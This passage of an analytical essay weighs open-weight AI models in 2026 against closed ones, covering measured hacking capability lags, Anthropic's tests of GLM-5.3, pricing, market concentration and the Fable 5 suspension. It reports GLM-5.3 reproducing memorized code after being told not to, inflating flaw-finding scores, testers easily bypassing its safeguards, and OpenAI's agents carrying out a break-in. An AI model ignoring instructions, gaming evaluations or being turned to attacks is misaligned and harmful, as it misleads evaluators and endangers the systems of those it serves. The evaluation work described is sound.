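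The calculation is too optimistic about defence in some ways, since one open flaw may be all an attacker needs and programmers keep adding new ones. It is too pessimistic in another, because two sides that use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer of their own. This supports publishing weights, since a defender who has the attackers' model can learn in advance which flaws they are likely to find. But the defender has to run the model and act on the results. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which is about organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, mainly warns that Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result assumes companies will invest in defence at all. If a company invests nothing, any attacker who makes an effort has the advantage.

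The argument from open-source software doesn't settle the matter either. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reports that the legal scholar Peter Swire accepted the argument for code but contrasted code with military secrets. An army gains little by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it. A model that is good at hacking fits neither case neatly. Publishing it helps people find flaws in everybody's code, and many of them will have no power to fix those flaws.

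### Software, missiles and viruses

Amodei doubted that broad access favours defenders in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer than a software fix. In the calculation, this means *s* stays close to zero for many months after a new virus appears, even if a model suggests a vaccine quickly.

According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that military technologies differ widely, and missiles probably favour the attacker. In chemistry and biology, the paper adds, even an excellent model for predicting protein shapes may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a slightly weaker model. It also points out that a better model stops being an advantage once a field approaches a ceiling. If an old model already gives a complete recipe for a poison, a defender gains little from a newer one.

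The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence for so large a claim. Defenders can also do a lot before an attack without developing a cure, such as screening DNA orders. But these measures don't depend much on access to open weights, so the argument that defenders need the weights is weaker in biology than in computer security.

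### How far open models trail at hacking

Most of the evidence comes from tests of three tasks: finding flaws in programs, turning known flaws into working attacks (called exploits), and moving through a network from one computer to the next. A model can be much better at one of these than at another, which explains many of the conflicting headlines.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the capability lag in hacking, the time that open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs a new open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to problems for someone with more than ten years' experience, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well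 as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier, and this result set the upper end of the estimate of four to seven months. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

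The lag has probably shrunk, but the exact amount is uncertain because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. AISI trusted the network result less than the short-task results, partly because it had few such networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also has no staff watching for intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

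The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lower price helps both an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets and a volunteer who wants to check one program every night.

In the United States, CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. Its full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), puts the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure what they could do.

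| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it.

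Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, reported in June that GLM-5.2 was on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They had tested it on investigating incidents and finding flaws. In CAISI's tests, it did worst at building exploits. These findings are compatible, and together they were good news for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws, while attackers have to exploit them.

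Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, fits the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an open-weight model could by then, at least sometimes, take over a small, badly defended network without help once somebody had given it access.

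The lag depends on the subject as well as the test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models in general ability by about three months on average. In CAISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since developers can prepare their models for public ones. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described the model as stronger than this result suggests.

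### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by the company's own figures scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. It was slightly better than Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model, at finding known flaws, but much worse at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported that in a six-hour test GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 247. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation.

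On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a private Anthropic set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of cases and Kimi K3 in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked these numbers at the time.

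Anthropic researchers also worked with the models. One gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of the researcher's time. At Z.ai's prices, the work cost $20.40. In another session, GLM-5.3 spent a day finding previously unknown flaws in a browser and built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page.

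The cheap Chrome attack is a reason to doubt that software is easy to defend because programmers can fix it in days. When a company publishes a fix, it also shows everyone where the flaw was. If a model can turn that information into an attack within hours, customers who install updates once a month are exposed for most of the month.

Tom's Hardware speculated that Anthropic published the report out of competitive interest, which may have influenced what the company emphasized. The company compared GLM-5.3 with a Mythos model from April instead of the stronger Mythos 5, which makes the gap look small. But a gap of four to five months between similar models agrees with the estimate from CAISI, which sells nothing. In the report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the same abilities could benefit defenders. They objected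 most to the model's lack of meaningful safeguards, and their testers easily bypassed those it had.

Tom's Hardware also thought that Anthropic had understated the cost. Running the full model takes about eight expensive AI chips, and Tom's Hardware estimated that generating 100 million tokens on rented ones would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. That estimate assumes the chips answer one request at a time, but servers normally handle many at once, which lowers the cost of each. An organized criminal gang could afford even the higher price, though a teenager probably could not.

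In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had done much better in similar but not identical tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine out of ten. The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore still seems clearer in attacks that need many steps in a row than in single exploits.

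Irregular also found a reason to distrust models' scores for finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 drew partly on code memorized from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. A model that has memorized the repaired version of a program can spot the flaw in the old one without being much good at finding new flaws. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Failure to follow instructions hurts defenders more than attackers, since a hospital has to trust the model with its own systems while a hacker uses it on somebody else's.

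### What people have done with open models

These tests show what models can do in a laboratory. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of how people use models, and each side has cited one incident.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on closed models got in its way. The case is especially useful to supporters of open weights because closed models carried out the attack and an open-weight one helped with the defence. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, also cites it as evidence that open models have a place in cyber defence.

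The case shows that filters can fail defenders in an emergency. The problem is not rare. When Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with a new filter, it admitted that the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. But the case is weaker evidence on whether open-weight models prevent attacks, because GLM-5.2 helped after the intruders were inside, and the company using it had unusual expertise in running open-weight models.

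The other incident came to light in August. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that somebody used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Safety advocates fear this kind of attack, but an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and it can direct a closed model as easily as an open-weight one. Showing that the attack needed open weights would require the name of the model and some sign that a closed provider would have stopped the attack.

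Attackers also use closed models. Anthropic studied people who used AI for hacking and found that the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of a year. Nobody has a comparable count for downloaded models, because their developers have no records of how people use them.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe wrote that the main change GLM-5.2 brought was that hackers could use it without a company keeping records. Hackers could already trick closed models, he wrote, but the company kept a log, and if it later discovered them it would also learn their methods and targets. He thought that fear of exposure had deterred many of them, and that with GLM-5.2 they could run long attacks on eight chips in a warehouse without anyone watching. He expected criminals to sell access to such models,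 as they already sell stolen passwords and malware.

This account of motives is plausible, but it is a forecast. Saxe expected the automated attacks within the year. He wanted to give far more defenders access to the best closed models, rather than ban open weights. He accepted that some attackers might get access too, because defenders had so far fixed newly discovered flaws faster than attackers had used them.

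### The lag as a warning

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time". While only a closed model has a dangerous capability, defenders with access to it can fix the flaws it finds before everyone has an equivalent. This helps explain why Anthropic decided in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and instead gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

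Just Security put the first group at about 50 partners. By June there were around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the University of Georgia's *Anthropic opens most powerful AI model to public with safeguards*. Fasano and colleagues reported that these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software by September. By comparison, people reported AI-discovered flaws in single digits or tens through most of 2025, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

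If the defenders in the earlier calculation had a better model, they might find 90 of the 100 flaws while attackers could still find only 50. The number open to attackers would then fall from 25 to 5 if defenders repaired everything they found, but only from 37.5 to 27.5 if they repaired half. Finding 10,000 flaws is easier than getting the repairs installed. Mozilla repaired several serious ones in its Firefox browser, which updates itself on most people's computers. Factories and hospitals often run old software for years, and no programme for finding flaws can make them install the repairs.

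Access also stayed narrow. The two hundred organizations include many companies whose software is widely used, so their repairs protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. But a small company with unusual software of its own, or a government outside the chosen countries, got no direct help. Even ordinary access was uncertain. In June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreigners from using it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). A defender in Brazil who relied on the model would have had good reason to prefer open weights, which nobody could switch off.

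Z.ai appealed to such people when it announced GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 projects, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* in eWeek. If its count is right, Z.ai did for free some of what Glasswing did for its partners, though its two-week delay gave defenders a much shorter head start over attackers than Glasswing did.

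In April, in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to find and use flaws without leaving traces. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 caught up at finding known flaws within about four months, so his estimate was roughly right but slightly too long. The wave of ransomware had not clearly arrived by the autumn, though attacks that leave no traces are hard to count.

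Both sides can cite the shrinking lag between closed and open-weight models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took it as a sign in June that restricting the best closed models no longer made much sense. If attackers will have the ability in four months anyway, withholding it hurts defenders more than attackers. A safety advocate can answer that four months was long enough to find 10,000 flaws, and that defenders had this warning only because a developer held a model back. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers and defenders would have gained access on the same day. The shorter lag also makes the next jump in capability more worrying, because there is less time to prepare for it.

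The two arguments are compatible. The value of a delay depends on how much defenders get done during it, and for software the evidence suggests that well-connected defenders get a lot done while slow ones do little. Supporters of open weights are right that keeping the best tools from most defenders wastes much of the delay. Giving more defenders early access would reduce that waste.

Defenders would need a much longer warning for biological threats. The fastest vaccine programmes in history took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to the first authorized doses, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. A lag of four to seven months would be too short even to get to the first doses. AISI measured the lag only for hacking and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

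## Whether open weights prevent monopoly

Supporters of open weights also argue that publication keeps a few companies from controlling AI. That argument can hold even if attackers gain as much from a release as defenders do. In 2026 nobody had a monopoly in the strict sense, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all offered strong closed models. People fear that so few companies could set prices, make it hard for customers to leave, decide what others may build, and control each new generation of models. There is good evidence that open weights help with prices, but only weak evidence that they prevent a few companies from controlling the strongest models.

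### Prices

A company that keeps its weights private decides who may sell its model. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable servers can sell access. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that the sellers range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and that competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

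In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for its R1 model. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, also a reasoning model. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer in price to its closed rivals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running several models of July 2026 through the same tests, which is a fairer measure than price per token because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer.

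| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 cost 29 per cent less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the slowest of the six models. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest, so closed developers also undercut one another. Open weights have their clearest advantage among cheap and mid-priced models, where *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that most of the best-value models were open.

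It is harder to tell whether open models have made closed ones cheaper. Between January 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's price per million output tokens fell from $60 for o1-preview to $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's rose from $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $50 for Fable 5. The newer models are much better, and nobody knows what they would have cost without Chinese competition.

Many customers also used closed models when open ones were cheaper. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models achieved about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 per cent less to run, yet closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was the better choice.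 The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that closed models received 96 per cent of the revenue.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10 per cent lower was used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company cut its price. But it does suggest that closed developers could charge more for important work without losing many customers.

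### Leaving a supplier

Customers became more willing to switch models in 2026. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2025, 62 per cent a year later, and 23 per cent in July 2026. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

While the four companies lost share, their traffic on OpenRouter rose nearly fortyfold over the same eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter also attracts customers who can easily switch models. Switching takes more work for a company that has connected Claude to its code and set up its permissions, and people who use a chatbot every day would lose the history it has built up about them.

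Besides saving money, a business may want an alternative to a closed model in case it loses access. The export controls of summer 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep working during that time.

Taboga points out that banks and hospitals need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded file does not come with one. A host such as Microsoft can promise to keep the service running, but it did not train the model and may be unwilling to take responsibility for what the model writes. Customers also need a host with enough capacity. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

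Running the largest models takes a great deal of hardware. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a common but heavy form of quantization, the weights alone need this much memory:

| Model | Number of weights | Memory | Nvidia H100 chips (80 GB each) needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 1, or a laptop |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1, or a home graphics card |
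| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Running Kimi K3 as a service requires more memory than the weights alone take up, because the machines also have to store the conversations in progress. Many universities and medium-sized companies could rent such machines, but few individuals could. Most people therefore have to use the model through a host, and some of the biggest hosts are among the world's largest companies. Users can still change hosts without changing models, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

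### Building on other people's models

The letter Microsoft published in July 2026 says open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. This is the best-supported of the claims. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its site, including over 113,000 based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Independent developers' models accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. Many of these developers compress or adapt larger companies' models so ordinary users can run them.

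Some businesses and researchers depend on being able to modify open-weight models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executives, offers only open-weight models in Tinker, its service for customizing models. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, notes that academics used Qwen for most of their work on a promising new training method, because it was good and they could modify it.

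About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular, or 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

Companies can also gain control of the tools used to run a model. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 changes to llama.cpp, the program that Georgi Gerganov wrote to run LLaMA on a laptop. Individuals made about 65 per cent of the changes in the project's first months and about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, which benefits when people get their models from its site. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models at home lets more people take part but gives chip makers and distributors a new kind of control.

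Their evidence shows growing influence more than exclusion. The program supports 17 kinds of hardware. Because its code is open, other programmers could continue it without Hugging Face, but they would have to replace the maintainers, which is much harder than copying the code.

### Control of the frontier

Outsiders who can adapt a finished model still have little influence over the next one. According to *Media Monitor*, the eight highest-ranked models on a widely used leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed. The ATOM Project estimates that the United States would need several clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips each just to lead in open models.

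DeepSeek is the best evidence that newcomers can compete with less money. It said that training the model behind R1 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, whereas Stanford researchers estimated $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are accurate, the company had expert staff and funding from a hedge fund.

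Some open-weight developers may also depend on the companies they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If the accusation, which is disputed, is right, these developers can keep up with the leading models cheaply but would find it harder to surpass them.

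Taboga gives a reason why copying may work poorly on long tasks. A model that imitates another learns from situations its teacher got into, and has little idea what to do after a mistake the teacher would not have made. If it has a chance *ε* of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

A 1 per cent chance of error at each step gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one error over ten steps and 87 per cent over two hundred. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a model can learn to recover from errors through its own training. But it fits the results of hacking tests, where open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on single exploits.

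Investors' reaction to Kimi K3 also suggests that an open release threatens some companies much more than others. Over two days in July, shares in Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that publish open weights, fell by 35 and 17 per cent respectively. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI fell by 5 per cent, and those for Anthropic by 1.8 per cent. These contracts trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, and other news moved prices that week, so the figures are only suggestive. They are consistent with Taboga's view that open weights shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. Customers buy a whole service, so a developer that sells little besides its model is the most exposed when somebody publishes a better one.

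A rival's release may still push closed developers to move faster. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index when it was released, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place, though outsiders don't know whether the company had already planned that date. Accelerationists would welcome the pressure, while safety advocates would worry that a hurried company might skip some testing.

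### Sponsors who can stop

The supply of open models depends on companies that have no obligation to keep releasing them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, more than twice the combined total for the next eight developers. Automated systems inflate such counts, especially for small models, but the lead is very large.

If Alibaba stopped publishing, people would keep the Qwen models they have, but these would lose ground to newer ones, as Llama did around the time Meta turned away from open releases. Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none a year later. Other laboratories would still release open models. The ATOM Project counted about twenty laboratories in each of China and the United States that were releasing good models in late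 2025, though many of the American ones published smaller models under more restrictive licences.

### Chinese leadership and the American accelerationists

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, according to Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 leading language models. In February 2026, 70 per cent of new adaptations were built on Chinese models, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. The Manhattan Institute cites a narrower lead from Hugging Face's own count, with Chinese models at 41 per cent of a year's downloads and American models at 36.5 per cent.

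Chinese developers also published the largest models. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, reports that the largest Chinese release each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Meta's Muse Spark Open narrowed that gap in October.

Low prices and generous licences help explain the lead. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which brings in more users. Chinese governments also support AI companies with investment funds and vouchers for computing power, though Taboga cautions that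 it is hard to tell how much subsidies lower a model's price.

Accelerationists who mainly want AI in as many hands as possible can welcome all this, because Chinese models do much to keep American companies from having the market to themselves. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that a ban on them would set "an awful precedent" and that the models might put some welcome pressure on prices.

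Open weights pose a harder problem for accelerationists who want America to stay ahead of China, because for now using the best open-weight model means that American start-ups build on Chinese work. The Trump administration, which favours rapid AI development, faced this conflict in July 2026. It considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models, according to Axios. Yet one of its advisers, David Sacks, warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could protect the largest companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had given $26 million to a pro-Trump political fund, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing".

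The worry about relying on Chinese models has some support. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the American government. It also admits there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. People who run such a model on their own computers need not send data to China, and Beijing can't switch it off, so they depend on China mostly for new versions.

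One solution is to publish better American models, as the ATOM Project urges with support from Jeremy Howard and the head of Hugging Face. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent safety tests. It concedes that these models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, which is a narrow range. The proposal would also let the few companies whose hold on AI it aims to weaken work together more closely.

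### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks warns of regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A safety test that costs a few million dollars is a small expense for Anthropic but could stop a start-up. Developers that can monitor their customers may also find some tests easier to pass. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of those models.

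Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the accusation. Its July statement opposed a ban that, as Amodei acknowledged, would have protected American companies from competition, and his testing rule would exempt start-ups and universities. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Anthropic would have had little reason to choose the stricter bill if it only wanted to burden its rivals.

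But a large company can bear such costs more easily than a smaller one, and Amodei's other proposals would hurt Chinese competitors. Regulatory capture can also happen without a plot, because people who sincerely fear open weights can write rules that end up protecting the companies they work for.

### What the open side sells

Forlini makes a similar accusation against the companies that oppose a ban. Nvidia needs customers for its chips, and two of its big ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Companies that run open-weight models could one day replace them as customers. Replit sells services built on other companies' models, so it gains when those models are cheap. Even OpenAI has a reason to object, since it doesn't want officials deciding which models companies may sell.

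The July letter's signatories include Amazon, CoreWeave, Lambda, Together AI and many other companies that rent out computers or host models, as well as investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. The letter's first request to policymakers is to expand access to computing power, which several signatories sell. Taboga finds a precedent in the spread of free software from the 1990s on, when companies that controlled something related to it, such as servers or customer relationships, often profited. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now sells it as part of its cloud service.

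Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, probably has a stronger hold on its market than any developer has on models. The letter claims that open weights also create rivalry among chip makers. llama.cpp supports many kinds of hardware, which is some evidence for this, but programmers have made nearly twice as many changes to it for Nvidia's chips as for Apple's, which come second. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

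A commercial motive doesn't make an argument false. Hosts compete on price no matter who profits, and nobody can recall published weights, however convenient that is for Anthropic. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word, as they did with Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and with Z.ai's own scores. Motive also helps predict what a company will leave out. For example, the letter doesn't mention biological weapons, and Amodei's reply doesn't mention customers who lost access to Fable.

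Admissions against a speaker's interest are stronger evidence than claims that serve it. Amodei granted that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and the signatories granted that modified models are hard to trace. The researchers are not all neutral. The Linux Foundation, which promoted the estimate of $25 billion in savings, signed the letter, and Nathan Lambert, who compiled the download figures, also campaigns for American open models. His figures come from public data, though, so others can check them.

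### Safety advocates who also fear concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, was first author on the 2023 paper that argued for withholding some highly capable models. According to *Media Monitor*, she considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. These positions are compatible because most models are not dangerous enough to withhold. Staged release, which her paper recommended, would delay the few that might be and leave the rest available to compete with closed models.

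Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of an authoritarian government. Publishing models would do little to stop such a government from secretly training a better one.

How much open weights help prevent monopoly depends on the kind of power. For a business that wants a fair price, a model four months behind the best is often a good substitute, but an army or a secret police force may gain a decisive advantage in those four months. Either can also run far more copies of a published model than its opponents can. Zuckerberg found this reassuring in 2024 because it would help governments keep criminals in check, but it would equally help them control their citizens.

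Amodei's remedies have a similar weakness, since chip controls and mandatory tests give more power to the government that enforces them. Safety advocates who distrust concentrated power have to trust that government or find a way to restrain it. The American government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos over a flaw whose seriousness Anthropic disputed.

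## Decentralization as a good in itself

Some people would want open weights even if closed models were cheap, came from many competing companies and never misbehaved. They think it is wrong for people to depend on AI that somebody else can change or switch off at will, even if nobody ever does.

### Owners and serfs

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI. He sees closed models as on loan, and contrasts the yeoman, a small farmer who owned his land, with the serf, who worked a lord's land and needed the lord's permission to leave.

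A serf with a generous lord might eat better than a yeoman with poor soil, but only while the lord stayed generous, and he had to be careful not to offend him. The yeoman has what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "non-domination", which means that nobody has the power to interfere with him at will. The serf lacks this even if his lord never interferes. By that standard, users of a closed model are in the serf's position even if the model refuses no reasonable request. A kinder company or a lower price would make them more comfortable, but they would still be in that position.

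Ownership matters more as AI gets closer to people's private lives. According to Begeek's *Pourquoi l'IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open models are even more important for robots than for chatbots, because a household robot will see its owner's home and family every day.

But few people can do much with what they own. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that his web browser is open source and that he could in principle modify it, but in practice "I'm stuck with what I'm given". He grants that a very capable AI might one day rewrite software for its owner, but he expects this to give people back only some control, because saying exactly what you want also takes skill. Downloadable models can also require permission to use. As Voss points out, the largest companies still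 need Meta's consent to use Llama. A narrower version of Alexander's argument still holds. Most owners of a model will never alter it, but they can be sure that it will keep working as it does now.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 supporters of open weights saw an example of what they feared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers around the world on 9 June. Amazon researchers then used it to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June Anthropic received a US government export control order that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included Anthropic's own employees who were not American citizens.

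CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a log of a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The thirty-seventh greeting, at 9:59 pm Eastern time, returned an error. Anthropic had withdrawn the model, which it had offered to hundreds of millions of people, less than five hours after the order arrived.

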